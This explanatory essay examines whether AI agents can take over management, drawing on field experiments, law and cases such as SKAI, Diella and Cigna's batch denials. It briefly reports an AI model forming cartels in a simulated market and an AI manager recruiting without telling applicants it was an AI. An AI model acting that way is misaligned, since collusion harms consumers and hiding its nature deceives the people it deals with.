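Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin agreed that heavier-than-air machines were impossible. Inventors had failed for centuries, and some had died trying. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Anyone who weighed this evidence fairly would have bet against the Wright brothers, who flew that December.

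The brothers' belief that flight was possible led them to ask why earlier attempts had failed and to produce evidence that didn't exist before. They studied how birds position their wings when they turn, whereas LeConte had looked only at weight. They divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and worked on each. They built a wind tunnel to study lift, tested many wing shapes, and found that the figures they had started from, by the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal, were too high.

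Felin and Holweg argue that a language model can't devise a company's strategy because it learns from what people have already written, while a company profits from having its own theory of what could be valuable. A strategy that any rival could get by asking the same model is unlikely to give a company an advantage.

They concede that they picked the example because it supports their argument, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is a delusion or ahead of its time. Their own history also suggests that belief in flight didn't set the Wrights apart. Lilienthal and the American scientist Samuel Langley believed in it too, but Lilienthal died attempting it and Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd weeks before the Wrights succeeded. The brothers differed mainly in how they tested their ideas, and an AI system can also break down a problem and run tests.

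Agreement with experts is a poor measure of how well an AI judges this kind of strategy. An AI that perfectly matched the leading scientists' scores in 1900 would have rejected the Wright brothers' plans. This weakens the case for using AI to screen business plans, at least when an investor is looking for the rare strange idea that works. Human panels have the same problem.

By 2026 AI systems had solved important open problems in mathematics, as de Neufville notes. Nobody had written down the answers, so the models could not have copied them. Felin and Holweg's statement that a language model cannot "generate new knowledge or solve new problems" is therefore wrong as a general claim.

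A narrower version of this claim may hold for strategy. In mathematics, as with the Fermat proof, a computer can check the result, so an AI system can try thousands of unpromising ideas and know when one has worked. A company has to act on an unpopular strategy to find out whether it was right. If the strategy is to enter a new market, the company gets one attempt, and even then success may owe more to luck or to a rival's mistake than to the strategy.

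Flight was somewhere in between, because the Wrights could test a wing in a tunnel before risking their lives on it. Many strategies also have parts that a company can test cheaply, like the retailer's advertising trials, and agents could look in those tests for results that contradict what the industry believes. The battery maker, for example, could find out whether warehouse owners would sign an advance order, but not whether they will still want the product in ten years.

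The battery simulation gives Felin and Holweg some support, because the newer models favoured the existing business over the uncertain one. But the models that beat the students had also learned from past text, so being a language model can't be enough to cause the bias. Developers may be able to train it away.

### Vision as a direction and as a belief

A "vision" can mean the direction a leader has chosen for an organisation, or a direction that other people believe in. An AI can propose a direction and argue for it, and its proposals may be good. A vision in the second sense exists only if employees, investors and suppliers are convinced.

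Choosing a plan and getting people to believe in it are connected, because belief can change how likely the plan is to work. Suppose a launch earns 10 if it succeeds and costs 20 if it fails. If the engineers believe in it and work on it willingly, its chance of success is 75% and its expected value is +2.5. If they don't, its chance of success is 60% and its expected value is −2. The launch is then worth attempting only under a leader the engineers trust, and a forecaster who ignores who is leading would get the probability wrong.

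An AI strategist is at a disadvantage if people are less committed to plans written by a machine, although getting people to follow a plan is a separate skill from choosing it. A little evidence that AI can weaken commitment comes from an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, summarised by the Academy of Management, in which managers evaluated strategic options under time pressure. Those with AI considered more factors, but they felt more overloaded and less responsible for the decision as their own, and their foresight was no better.

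## Motivating, persuading and developing people

If engineers work harder for a leader they trust, a company that replaces that leader with an AI agent may lose some of that effort. How much it loses depends on where the trust comes from.

### Why relationships might resist automation

Suppose a manager asks an engineer to spend six months on a dull project and promises a $1,000 bonus if the work is good. A court could not enforce the promise, because no contract could define "good" precisely enough. Economists call this a relational contract, in which each side keeps its word because it wants the other's cooperation later.

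Say that breaking the promise saves the manager $1,000 but costs $100 a month in lost goodwill for as long as the two work together. If the chance that they will still be working together next month is always *p*, the expected cost of breaking the promise is

100 × *p* / (1 − *p*).

When *p* is 95%, the cost is $1,900 and the manager pays the bonus. When *p* is 80%, the cost is $400 and a selfish manager doesn't pay. Employees therefore have reason to discount the promises of a manager who is about to move on. They have a similar reason to discount an AI agent's promises, because the company can replace the agent or change its instructions overnight. Anyone who relies on the agent's promises is relying on the company to keep them.

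*AI v.s. Humans as Managers* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2026) models a firm's choice between a human and an AI manager. The worker's job is harder in some weeks than in others, and only the worker knows for certain which. A human manager can pick up on this and ease off. An AI manager has only public information, but it is better at carrying out its threats. In the model, human managers become more attractive the more the firm values the future, while a higher minimum wage pushes firms towards AI and stricter supervision. The paper does not test the model against data, and an AI manager that talked to workers every day might know more about their circumstances than the model assumes.

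People also learn from how managers spend their time and what they put at risk. When a chief executive gives up a day to visit an unhappy customer, the customer learns how much the company values the account. An AI agent could send every customer a warm message for almost nothing, so each customer would learn very little from it. In 1998, the economist Benjamin Hermalin based a theory of leadership on a related idea, leading by example. A founder who puts personal savings into a launch gives the engineers a better reason to believe in it than one who only praises it. This may partly explain why the chief executives in the Harvard study spent 61% of their time face to face. A company without human managers can still show that it is serious by spending money, such as by refunding a customer, but it has no manager who can give up time or risk a reputation.

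Finally, people admit some things only to those they trust, such as that they don't understand a new system. As with Block's world model, they may tell an AI agent less if they think their bosses can read everything. But people can gossip or hold a grudge, so a nervous new employee may prefer to ask a program a basic question.

### What good managers add

Good managers make a large difference to their workers. In *The Value of Bosses*, Lazear, Shaw and Stanton (2015) studied the output of technology-based service workers at one company. Replacing a boss in the bottom 10% with one in the top 10% raised a nine-person team's output by more than adding a tenth worker would (about 11%). They estimated that an average boss produces about as much as 1.75 average workers. Workers with better bosses were also less likely to leave.

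An AI manager would be useful even if it outperformed only the worst bosses. But supervisors hire, assign work, teach, motivate and reward, and an estimate of their total effect doesn't show how much of it depends on their relationships with workers.

Hoffman and Tadelis (2021), in *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards*, studied only managers' interpersonal skills, which they measured with a survey of employees at a large high-tech firm. Employees whose managers had better people skills were much less likely to quit. The pattern held for new hires and for workers who had switched managers, which Hoffman and Tadelis checked in case friendly employees both rate their managers highly and stay longer. Better people skills did not consistently improve the other outcomes in the study, so at this firm good managers seem to have helped keep employees without clearly improving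 their performance.

*Making the Invisible Hand Visible* (Minni, 2024) found that good managers moved more of their workers to other jobs inside the firm, both sideways and upwards, a gain that depends less on personal ties. The data covered 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at a multinational over ten years. Minni defined good managers as the 30% whom the firm promoted fastest, and used the firm's practice of rotating managers between teams to estimate their effect.

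Seven years after getting a good manager, workers earned 30% more and did better on objective measures of performance, according to a later abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The value of good management, and also talent allocation* (2025). The abstract also estimates that doubling the share of good managers would raise output per worker by 61%, but this is an extrapolation, and a firm may not be able to find that many.

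The gains lasted after the managers left the firm. This suggests they came at least partly from workers moving into more suitable jobs, since gains from trying harder for a boss they liked should have faded when the boss left. Software could hold much of the information needed to match people to jobs, such as what each person does well, which jobs are open, and how people with similar records fared after a move. It would also have no reason to hold on to a good worker, as a manager with targets to meet might. Recognizing that someone could do a job they had never tried would be harder for software, because a manager may learn this only by talking to them.

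Matching people to jobs therefore seems to be the easiest part of a good manager's contribution to automate, and persuading employees not to quit the hardest.

### AI as coach and judge

Performance feedback combines information with a relationship, and a field experiment separated AI's effect on each. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 recent hires at a financial services company who phoned customers with overdue debts. Every day for a month, either an AI system or an experienced manager checked five of each employee's calls and emailed the employee a list of mistakes and suggestions for better wording. The company randomised who wrote the feedback and, separately, whom it named as the author, so some employees got AI feedback under a manager's name and others got a manager's feedback under the AI's.

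| Actual author | Author the company named | Money collected per day (local currency) | Mistakes from week 1 gone by week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Manager | 11,882 | 18.4 |
| AI | AI | 11,212 | 14.1 |
| Manager | Manager | 10,489 | 6.3 |
| Manager | AI | 9,994 | 5.3 |

Employees who got the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who got a manager's. The AI found more than twice as many mistakes as managers did in the same number of calls. But employees who believed that an AI had written their feedback collected 5.4% less than those who believed a manager had. They trusted the feedback less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI.

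A company that lied about its AI feedback would have collected 13.3% more than one that used managers and said so. A company that was honest about the AI would have collected 6.9% more, about half the gain. The experiment lasted only a month, and the employees never found out about the lie. In a real company they probably would, and the company could then lose more than it had gained by lying.

The emails mentioned only an unnamed "manager in the quality control department", so neither kind of feedback came from someone the employee knew. These managers also had no say over promotions. The experiment shows that AI can do better than people at finding and explaining mistakes in routine calls, but it doesn't compare AI with a trusted boss.

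Tong and colleagues also found that the penalty for disclosing the use of AI was smaller among employees who had been at the company longer. They suggest that firms use AI to coach veterans and people to coach novices. But the study included no veterans, since its longest-serving employee had joined only seven months earlier. In the experiment with AI supervisors for sales workers, the weakest workers improved and the strongest got worse, which suggests the opposite.

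In a much smaller trial at Student Marketing Agency in Canada, 26 employees and their boss, Hannu Rauma, tried an AI manager that helped with schedules and sent reminders. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* reports that the AI got people to plan their days in advance 44% of the time, a human manager 45%, and the two together 72%. The 72% is weak evidence because each group had about nine people and the AI's maker helped run the study. Rauma said relations with the staff had improved because he no longer had to spend every conversation solving problems. If that is typical, automating reminders could leave managers on better terms with their staff.

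Judging people is more delicate than coaching them because their pay depends on it. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, hired 382 Minecraft players to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. After each round, a manager rated the player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the player earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI manager that followed rules set by people paid an average of 18 cents, but its players felt treated just as fairly and stayed just as motivated.

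Workers with human managers felt unfairly treated when they got a lower rating than they had given themselves, and well treated when they got a higher one. Under the rule-based AI, this difference in perceived fairness was about half as large. Dong and colleagues think people are less inclined to see disrespect in a machine's decision. If so, an AI manager may be good at delivering bad news and poor at giving praise.

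This tolerance had limits. A second AI manager, which had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents, and its workers became less motivated and felt less fairly treated. The experiment also lasted about 40 minutes and did not let managers and workers talk to each other, so they had no chance to build a relationship. Dong and colleagues see the workers' tolerance as a warning that AI could cut pay without provoking the anger that normally restrains employers.

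Workers may also change how they work when an AI judges them. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that people doing a real task in an online experiment produced more when they knew an AI would assess them, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. They also used more outside tools, including language models, though this did not seem to explain the difference. People's gender bias toward human managers carried over to AI ones in *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2026), which studied teams of three where a human or an AI picked the best performer.

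### Interviewing applicants and collecting debts

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The recruiters, who worked for the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions, expected the AI to be worse at interviewing. The agent told applicants it was an AI, which at least one AI manager recruiting for a real business has not done. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters, and human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and a written test.

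Of the applicants whom the AI interviewed, 9.73% got a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those whom a person interviewed. The applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month.

Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by the AI than to those they interviewed themselves. More generous scoring doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, because among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. The 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's study also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

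When applicants could choose between the AI and a human recruiter, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, although they found the AI less natural. The rate of reported gender discrimination was 3.30% with the AI and 5.98% with human recruiters. The AI had technical trouble in 7% of cases, and 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI.

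Jabarian and Henkel attribute the better results to the information gathered in the interviews. The AI covered more of the required topics, and did so more consistently than more than a hundred recruiters could, while still adapting its questions to each applicant. It has this advantage because many people would otherwise conduct the same interview differently. A chief executive who interviews four candidates for finance director has no such inconsistency to remove, and may also be trying to win the candidates over. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also cautions that the results come from one recruitment provider, one labour market and one type of job.

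AI interviews can also select people by their willingness to spend time on them. In *Better Together* (2025), an experiment with job candidates on a recruitment platform, only about a quarter of those invited completed a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. Those who did may have wanted the job more, so the time applicants spend may signal motivation even without a human interviewer.

Job applicants want the job they are discussing, but managers often have to ask people to do things they would rather not do, such as work a weekend or join a tedious committee. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied such requests at a Chinese consumer lender whose human and AI callers pressed borrowers to repay overdue loans. The lender randomly assigned some new cases to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers from the start.

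By the fifth day, the AI callers had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers had. People then took over all the cases and narrowed the gap to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 payments. A first call from an inexperienced human collector also recovered less, but people made up that loss within days.

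The broken promises are the most informative result. On the first call that borrowers answered, 21 percentage points fewer of them promised to pay when the caller was an AI rather than a human, and those who did promise the AI were more likely to break their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine and less embarrassed to let one down. This fits the idea that promises between people rest on a relationship, although these borrowers had never met the human callers either, so a stranger's voice was apparently enough to create some sense of obligation.

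In the two experiments on debt collection, AI was better than managers at telling human collectors what they had done wrong, but worse than human collectors at getting borrowers to pay. A weakness of this comparison is that the lender's AI callers date from around 2021, while the interviewer was much newer. The AI callers' conversations with borrowers were 31 seconds shorter on average than those of human callers. A current voice model might hold people's attention longer, but it is less clear that it would make a promise to pay feel more binding.

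### What leadership skill consists of

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) studied people leading AI agents, rather than the reverse. Each of 249 leaders solved puzzles with six teams of three people and six of three GPT-4o agents. In each puzzle, such as working out why a machine had broken down, every member held some clues the others lacked. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues and say how likely each answer was.

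Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one below average solved 10%. Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with AI agents, with a correlation of 0.81 after a correction for measurement noise and 0.67 before it. When Weidmann and colleagues controlled for skills such as typing speed and puzzle-solving, the corrected correlation was still 0.69. In both kinds of team, good leaders asked more questions, had more back-and-forth and used "we" more often.

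If the same leadership habits work on both people and AI agents, which have no loyalty to anyone, much of leadership must consist of drawing out and combining information, which AI systems can learn to do. The exception was emotion: leaders who expressed more positive feeling did better with human followers, but this link was about half as strong with AI followers.

The puzzles also left out most of what makes leading people hard. The followers had no reason to hide their clues, no other job offers and no future with the leader, so the test provides little evidence about information that people share only with someone they trust. The correlation shows that AI agents can stand in for followers in a test of leadership, at $23 a participant instead of $114. It doesn't show that an AI could lead people, because the experiment never made an AI the leader.

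### When the subordinates are AI too

All this evidence concerns people who work for or deal with AI. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company where AI also does the work that people now do under managers, assuming AI that can do basically anything a person can. Such a company could copy its best manager as many times as it liked. All of Google's 30,000 middle managers, for example, could be copies of one AI chief executive. The copies would share what they learned, and none would pursue a private goal at the company's expense.

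In a firm staffed by AI agents, the reasons why relationships resist automation would mostly disappear. Nobody has to promise agents a bonus, and they don't need to see the boss give up a weekend before they commit to a project. A manager agent could read a subordinate's records instead of earning its trust.

Patel gives only a 25% chance that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and current agents give one reason for doubt. Each sepsis team ran on a single model, yet its members still left problems for one another to solve. Copying a manager removes conflicts of interest more reliably than it prevents coordination failures.

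A stronger reply is that the company still has to deal with people outside it, such as customers, investors, regulators and business partners, who have their own interests and can refuse to cooperate. Patel accepts part of this and expects a worse conflict of interest between AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and shareholders, who would know almost nothing about it. Those shareholders would have a greater need for someone they trust.

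Firms may also automate management before other work. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of AI's effects, describes companies with human boards and some human employees but effectively no human managers. These companies would still have the relationship problem, but not the people who now handle it. An AI manager would still have to ask a technician to work through a holiday, and the technician might treat a promise to the AI as lightly as the borrowers did.

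Some relationships outside the company will weaken as the other side automates too. An AI purchasing agent that compares quotes won't be influenced by a visit from the supplier's chief executive, but such a visit may matter a great deal to a person who has to approve a new factory or lend the money for it.

Even so, the reply gives more reason to think people will keep doing relationship work than to think managers will keep their jobs. Imagine a company with 2,000 employees, 200 managers and 50 outside relationships that need a person. If AI agents replaced the employees, most of the managers would have no staff to motivate. If one person could look after ten of the relationships, the company would need five people for them.

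## Who answers for a decision

The five people in that imagined company would also have to answer for what its AI agents did. If an agent dismissed someone unlawfully or fixed prices with a rival, a court would look for a person or a company to hold responsible.

An IBM training manual from nearly 50 years ago warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concluded that it must therefore never make a management decision. *The looming AI risk* (2026), an article from the Swiss business school IMD, quotes the manual with approval. The conclusion follows only if nobody else can answer for what the computer does. A bank, for example, answers for any withdrawal its cash machine wrongly refuses. Whether anyone can answer for a computer's management decisions depends on what accountability consists of.

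### What accountability requires

An accountable person must be identifiable, able to explain a decision and liable to a penalty. The prospect of that penalty must also influence how they act, or it prevents nothing. Suppose a company's AI agent wrongly dismisses a warehouse worker for theft. The worker could try to hold the agent, the company or the developer of the AI model to account.

A worker dismissed through an AI agent can easily identify the company, because they have a contract with it. Finding the responsible person inside the company is harder, since one manager may have bought the system, another may have set its rules and a third may have clicked "approve". The agent is also hard to identify, because thousands of copies of the same model may be running and the company may have changed the agent's instructions since the dismissal. A log of the model version, the instructions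 and the data would solve most of this problem. The developer is identifiable too, but it supplied a general-purpose model and probably knows nothing about the worker.

An agent will give reasons for a decision when asked, but those reasons may be plausible and have little to do with what produced it. Human managers do this too. Unlike a manager, an agent can be tested by running the same case again with one fact changed. Suppose it recommends dismissing a worker in 80 of 100 runs when the worker's age is given as 60, and in 40 of 100 when it is given as 30. Then age affected the recommendation, whatever reasons the agent gave. The company can run this test only if it has kept the records and can still run the same version of the model. The developer can describe how it trained the model, but this rarely explains a single dismissal.

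An agent owns nothing and can't go to prison. Shutting it down is a mild punishment when its owner can start another copy. The law could let agents own property and pay damages, as it does for companies. A legislature could also require every agent to carry insurance, but the owner would pay the premiums, so the requirement would really ensure that the owner can compensate victims. A company that uses an agent can pay damages, and its managers can lose their jobs or, for some offences, go to prison. The agent's developer can also pay, unless its contract passes the cost back to the company.

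The effect of a penalty on behaviour is the hardest part to secure, even with people. Suppose a manager has to approve the agent's dismissals. A careful check takes time worth *c* to the manager and catches every mistake. The agent is wrong in a share *e* of cases, a wrongful dismissal comes to light with probability *q*, and the manager then pays a penalty *F*. A selfish manager does the check only if

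*e* × *q* × *F* > *c*.

If a check costs $100, the agent is wrong 5% of the time, and half of its mistakes come to light, the penalty has to exceed $4,000 to keep anyone checking. The penalty has to rise as the agent becomes more reliable. If the agent is wrong only 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $20,000. The check may still be worth doing. If a wrongful dismissal costs the worker $50,000, and checking prevents one in every 100 cases, each check saves $500 on average, five times what it costs.

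A penalty affects an agent only if someone has trained or instructed it to avoid the penalty. Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in a simulated market. In a real market, a fine for this would have changed its behaviour only if someone had then altered its training, instructions or memory.

A legislature could remove some of the obstacles to accountable AI agents by requiring logs and insurance. But a statute can't settle how well agents explain their decisions or respond to penalties, because that depends on their design.

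### Directors must be human

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the state code's *§ 141. Board of directors* requires each director to be a "natural person", the legal term for a human being. California and Nevada have the same rule, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a post on a corporate law blog.

The Delaware section gives a company's management to its board, or to others "under the direction of" the board. An AI agent can't sit on the board, but the section doesn't limit how much work an agent can do under the board. A company could have an agent run most of its operations if the directors actually directed the agent.

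The directors would then have a duty to oversee the agent. Delaware's courts developed this duty from the 1996 Caremark case. Directors have to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal problems to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that senior executives owe a similar duty. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so a board that supervised its agents honestly but badly would usually escape liability. A board that let an agent set every price and never asked for reports on whether it was colluding with competitors would be more likely to be held liable.

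British law is looser. Every company needs at least one human director, but the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* say the others can be any legal person, including another company. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't be a director, but a company that is a director could vote however its agent recommended. That company would need a human director of its own, so there would still be a person to hold responsible. Parliament legislated in 2015 to ban corporate directors, with a few exceptions, but *Appointing and resigning company directors*, by the law firm Burness Paull, says the ban is not yet in force.

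Daeenabi argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that American states should let companies choose AI directors to serve alongside people and organisations. In Daeenabi's view, the rule that directors must be human exists mostly for historical reasons and fits badly with the freedom of contract that American business law usually favours.

Companies serve as directors on some British boards, which shows that a board can work when some of its members aren't human. They are a weaker precedent for AI directors than they seem, because a company, unlike an AI, has assets and people of its own. If Delaware allowed AI directors, it would have to decide who pays when one breaches its duties. If the human directors paid, they would be supervising the AI much as they would any other system. If the AI's owner or developer paid, that company would have a reason to control how the AI voted, and shareholders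 might prefer to have a representative of that company on the board instead.

### An AI director, an observer and a minister

Three organisations already seem to have given AI a place in their top leadership. SKAI, the AI system at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has the most formal power. The fund owns large stakes in the country's oil, mining, energy and transport companies. In *First in the Region* (2025), it announced that SKAI, which analyses board decisions going back to 2008, had become an independent board member with voting rights. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI would vote on matters such as strategy and finance.

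SKAI's vote matters only when the human directors are closely divided. When it joined in September 2025, the board had six human members, so it could have broken a 3–3 tie. A seventh human member joined in December. If all seven vote, SKAI can turn a 4–3 result into a tie but can't give the losing side a majority. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held in 2025 after its election, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, but attendance doesn't show whether it changed any decision.

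It isn't clear that Kazakh law allows the appointment. Ospanov (2025), a lawyer in Central Asia, points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that under the law on joint-stock companies, only natural persons can be directors. The fund replied that under its own special statute, the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov thinks the statute settles who chooses the directors but not who is eligible.

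Voting is also a problem. Directors may not delegate their functions, but SKAI can't sign a ballot and needs people to upload its documents and set up its part in meetings. The fund held 16 of its 21 board meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot, so this affects most of its decisions.

Only a shareholder, or a director who voted against the decision or missed the meeting, could challenge it on these grounds, and the government is the only shareholder. A challenge therefore seems unlikely, but one could affect the large borrowings and asset sales that the board approves. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in. The fund would have to pay the compensation, since SKAI has no money.

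Later documents describe SKAI more modestly. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft listing document for a railway company the fund owns, calls it "an additional member on a pilot basis". The fund's sustainability report, *Board of Directors*, reports four independent directors, all human. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes SKAI as a new tool for improving governance. It may be useful as one, but it is odd to call a system independent when other people choose its documents and settings.

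The AI that attends board meetings at International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, has no vote. IHC (2024) introduced Aiden Insight, which the technology company G42 built with Microsoft, as a "non-voting observer" that would analyse data and offer advice during discussions. It was still an observer when IHC (2025) introduced a second version. Kole (2024), in *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards*, nevertheless called it the first AI board member in the Middle East, and noted that a Hong Kong investment firm had given a program called Vital a board seat a decade earlier.

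In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced an AI system called Diella as a member of the cabinet that would make public contracts "100% incorruptible". According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the president's decree appointing the cabinet didn't list Diella among the ministers, and it made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions. The system was still answering simple questions on a government website, as it had before the announcement.

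Diella's duties seem to have changed little since then. The government has described bringing AI into public procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). In November 2026, Diella presented a new procurement system by video message (24 Orë, *Më pak burokraci*). The state broadcaster reported the same day that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella (Kokonozi, 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

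When disputes arose over Diella, Albania's virtual minister, people turned to the humans behind it. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha is suing the government and says she never agreed to the use of her face and voice for the avatar. *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over alleged bid-rigging. An incorruptible program would not make procurement honest if the people who ran it could choose its data or ignore its advice.

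### Dismissal by software

Few companies will put an AI on the board, but many already let software influence who keeps a job, as Amazon does in its warehouses. In one case, people dismissed an employee on the recommendation of an AI store manager.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects, which clearly include losing a job. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

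Companies could seemingly get around the word "solely" by adding a person who clicks "approve". Regulators' guidance tries to prevent this by requiring meaningful oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a dismissal score might count as the decision if managers nearly always followed it.

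The EU's Platform Work Directive has stricter rules for people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, give those staff the authority to override the systems, and protect them from punishment for doing so. Workers can demand an explanation and a review of decisions that affect them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

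The EU's AI Act classes AI systems used for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring and some kinds of task allocation as high-risk. Employers that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

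American workers have much less protection, because in nearly every state an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

A rule that a human must make a decision does not by itself require the human to think about it. A company could comply by hiring one person to approve whatever the software recommends.

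### Approval in name only

Something like this reportedly happened at the American health insurer Cigna. According to IMD, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that a Cigna algorithm compared patients' diagnoses with a list of approved procedures and routed the mismatches for denial. The algorithm was far simpler than an AI agent. Doctors then signed off the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, and one doctor denied more than 60,000 claims in a month. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off 50 took ten seconds.

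Cigna disputed the reporting. It said that the system sped up payments to doctors and that the reviews took place after patients had been treated. Patients could still be left with the bill.

Doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial weren't really reviewing the cases. At that rate, 60,000 denials take 20 hours. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, the same cases would take 5,000 hours, or about 31 doctors working full time for the month.

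The Cigna doctors had signed the denials, so a regulator or employer could have identified and punished them. But they hadn't read the files, so they could at most have explained the rule, not why a particular patient's claim failed. The risk of punishment evidently didn't make them read more, perhaps because few patients learned how the insurer had decided.

Cigna's review shows that a signature can satisfy a formal requirement without adding any judgement, though not every human review is this empty. The signature also gives the company someone to blame. IMD asks whether managers in such systems are "simply there to absorb blame when something goes wrong". Blaming the reviewer would be unfair, and it would also fail as a deterrent because the reviewer has little control over the result.

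### What a reviewer would need

IMD sensibly recommends that companies protect time for deliberation, let managers override the software, and judge managers on the quality of their decisions as well as their speed. But whether a company has the time depends on how many decisions it makes. A company that dismisses 50 people a year could spend two hours on each case, or 100 hours in total, whereas Cigna would have needed those 31 doctors to do the work of one.

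Reviewers also need information that the software didn't have. A warehouse manager who sees only the scan record will reach the same conclusion as the software, so the manager has to hear from the worker too. Reviewers could also form a view before they see the recommendation, which would make them less likely to look only for reasons to agree with it.

A manager's power to refuse an AI agent's recommendation has to be real. If rejecting a recommendation means writing a page and accepting it takes a click, most managers will accept, especially if their boss praises them for speed or asks why they overruled a system that cost millions.

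A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding, say, 100 deliberately wrong recommendations to a few thousand real ones, counting how many the reviewers reject, and removing any wrong ones they miss before those take effect. The test would show whether a reviewer who has never rejected anything is working with an excellent system or not reading.

Carefully checking a sample can be better than glancing at everything when decisions are made in huge numbers. In the 20 hours it took to deny 60,000 claims, a doctor could have read 240 files at five minutes each. If 2% of the denials were wrong and the 240 files were chosen at random, they would contain about five errors, and the chance of finding at least one would be above 99%. Someone could then correct the rule. But the other 1,195 or so wrongly denied patients would get no help unless they appealed or the company reviewed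 its old cases.

Some companies could avoid much of this problem by letting software make only the decisions that favour the person affected. An insurer's agent could approve claims by itself and send every proposed denial to a doctor. An employer's agent could grant requests for leave but not refuse them. The company would lose money when the software was too generous, so it would have a reason to keep the software accurate. The arrangement saves little if most cases end in refusal, as when hundreds of people apply for one job.

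IMD goes further and argues that humans must always make the decisions that affect people's lives. That rule would bar software even from decisions in a person's favor, and it would keep people in charge even where they make more mistakes than the software. A patient might reasonably prefer an accurate algorithm with a good appeals process to a tired doctor. The case for human decisions is stronger for dismissals, where the records often lack relevant facts and the worker may want to explain their side to someone who can change the outcome.

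The people who design the process also have to answer for its decisions. The doctor who signed 60,000 denials made a choice, and so did whoever built a system that let one doctor sign that many. If a company expects a manager to review 50 dismissals in an hour, both the manager and the executive who set that target should answer for the mistakes.

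## AI agents put in charge of real businesses

The tests described so far mostly cover one part of a manager's job at a time. Since 2025, a few organisations have given an AI agent a whole business to run, with real money and, in some cases, human staff. Andon Labs, which makes the simulated vending machine test, ran most of these trials. Its agents eventually sold snacks to office workers at a profit, but the shop and the café they run for the public have both lost money.

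### A shop in a lunchroom

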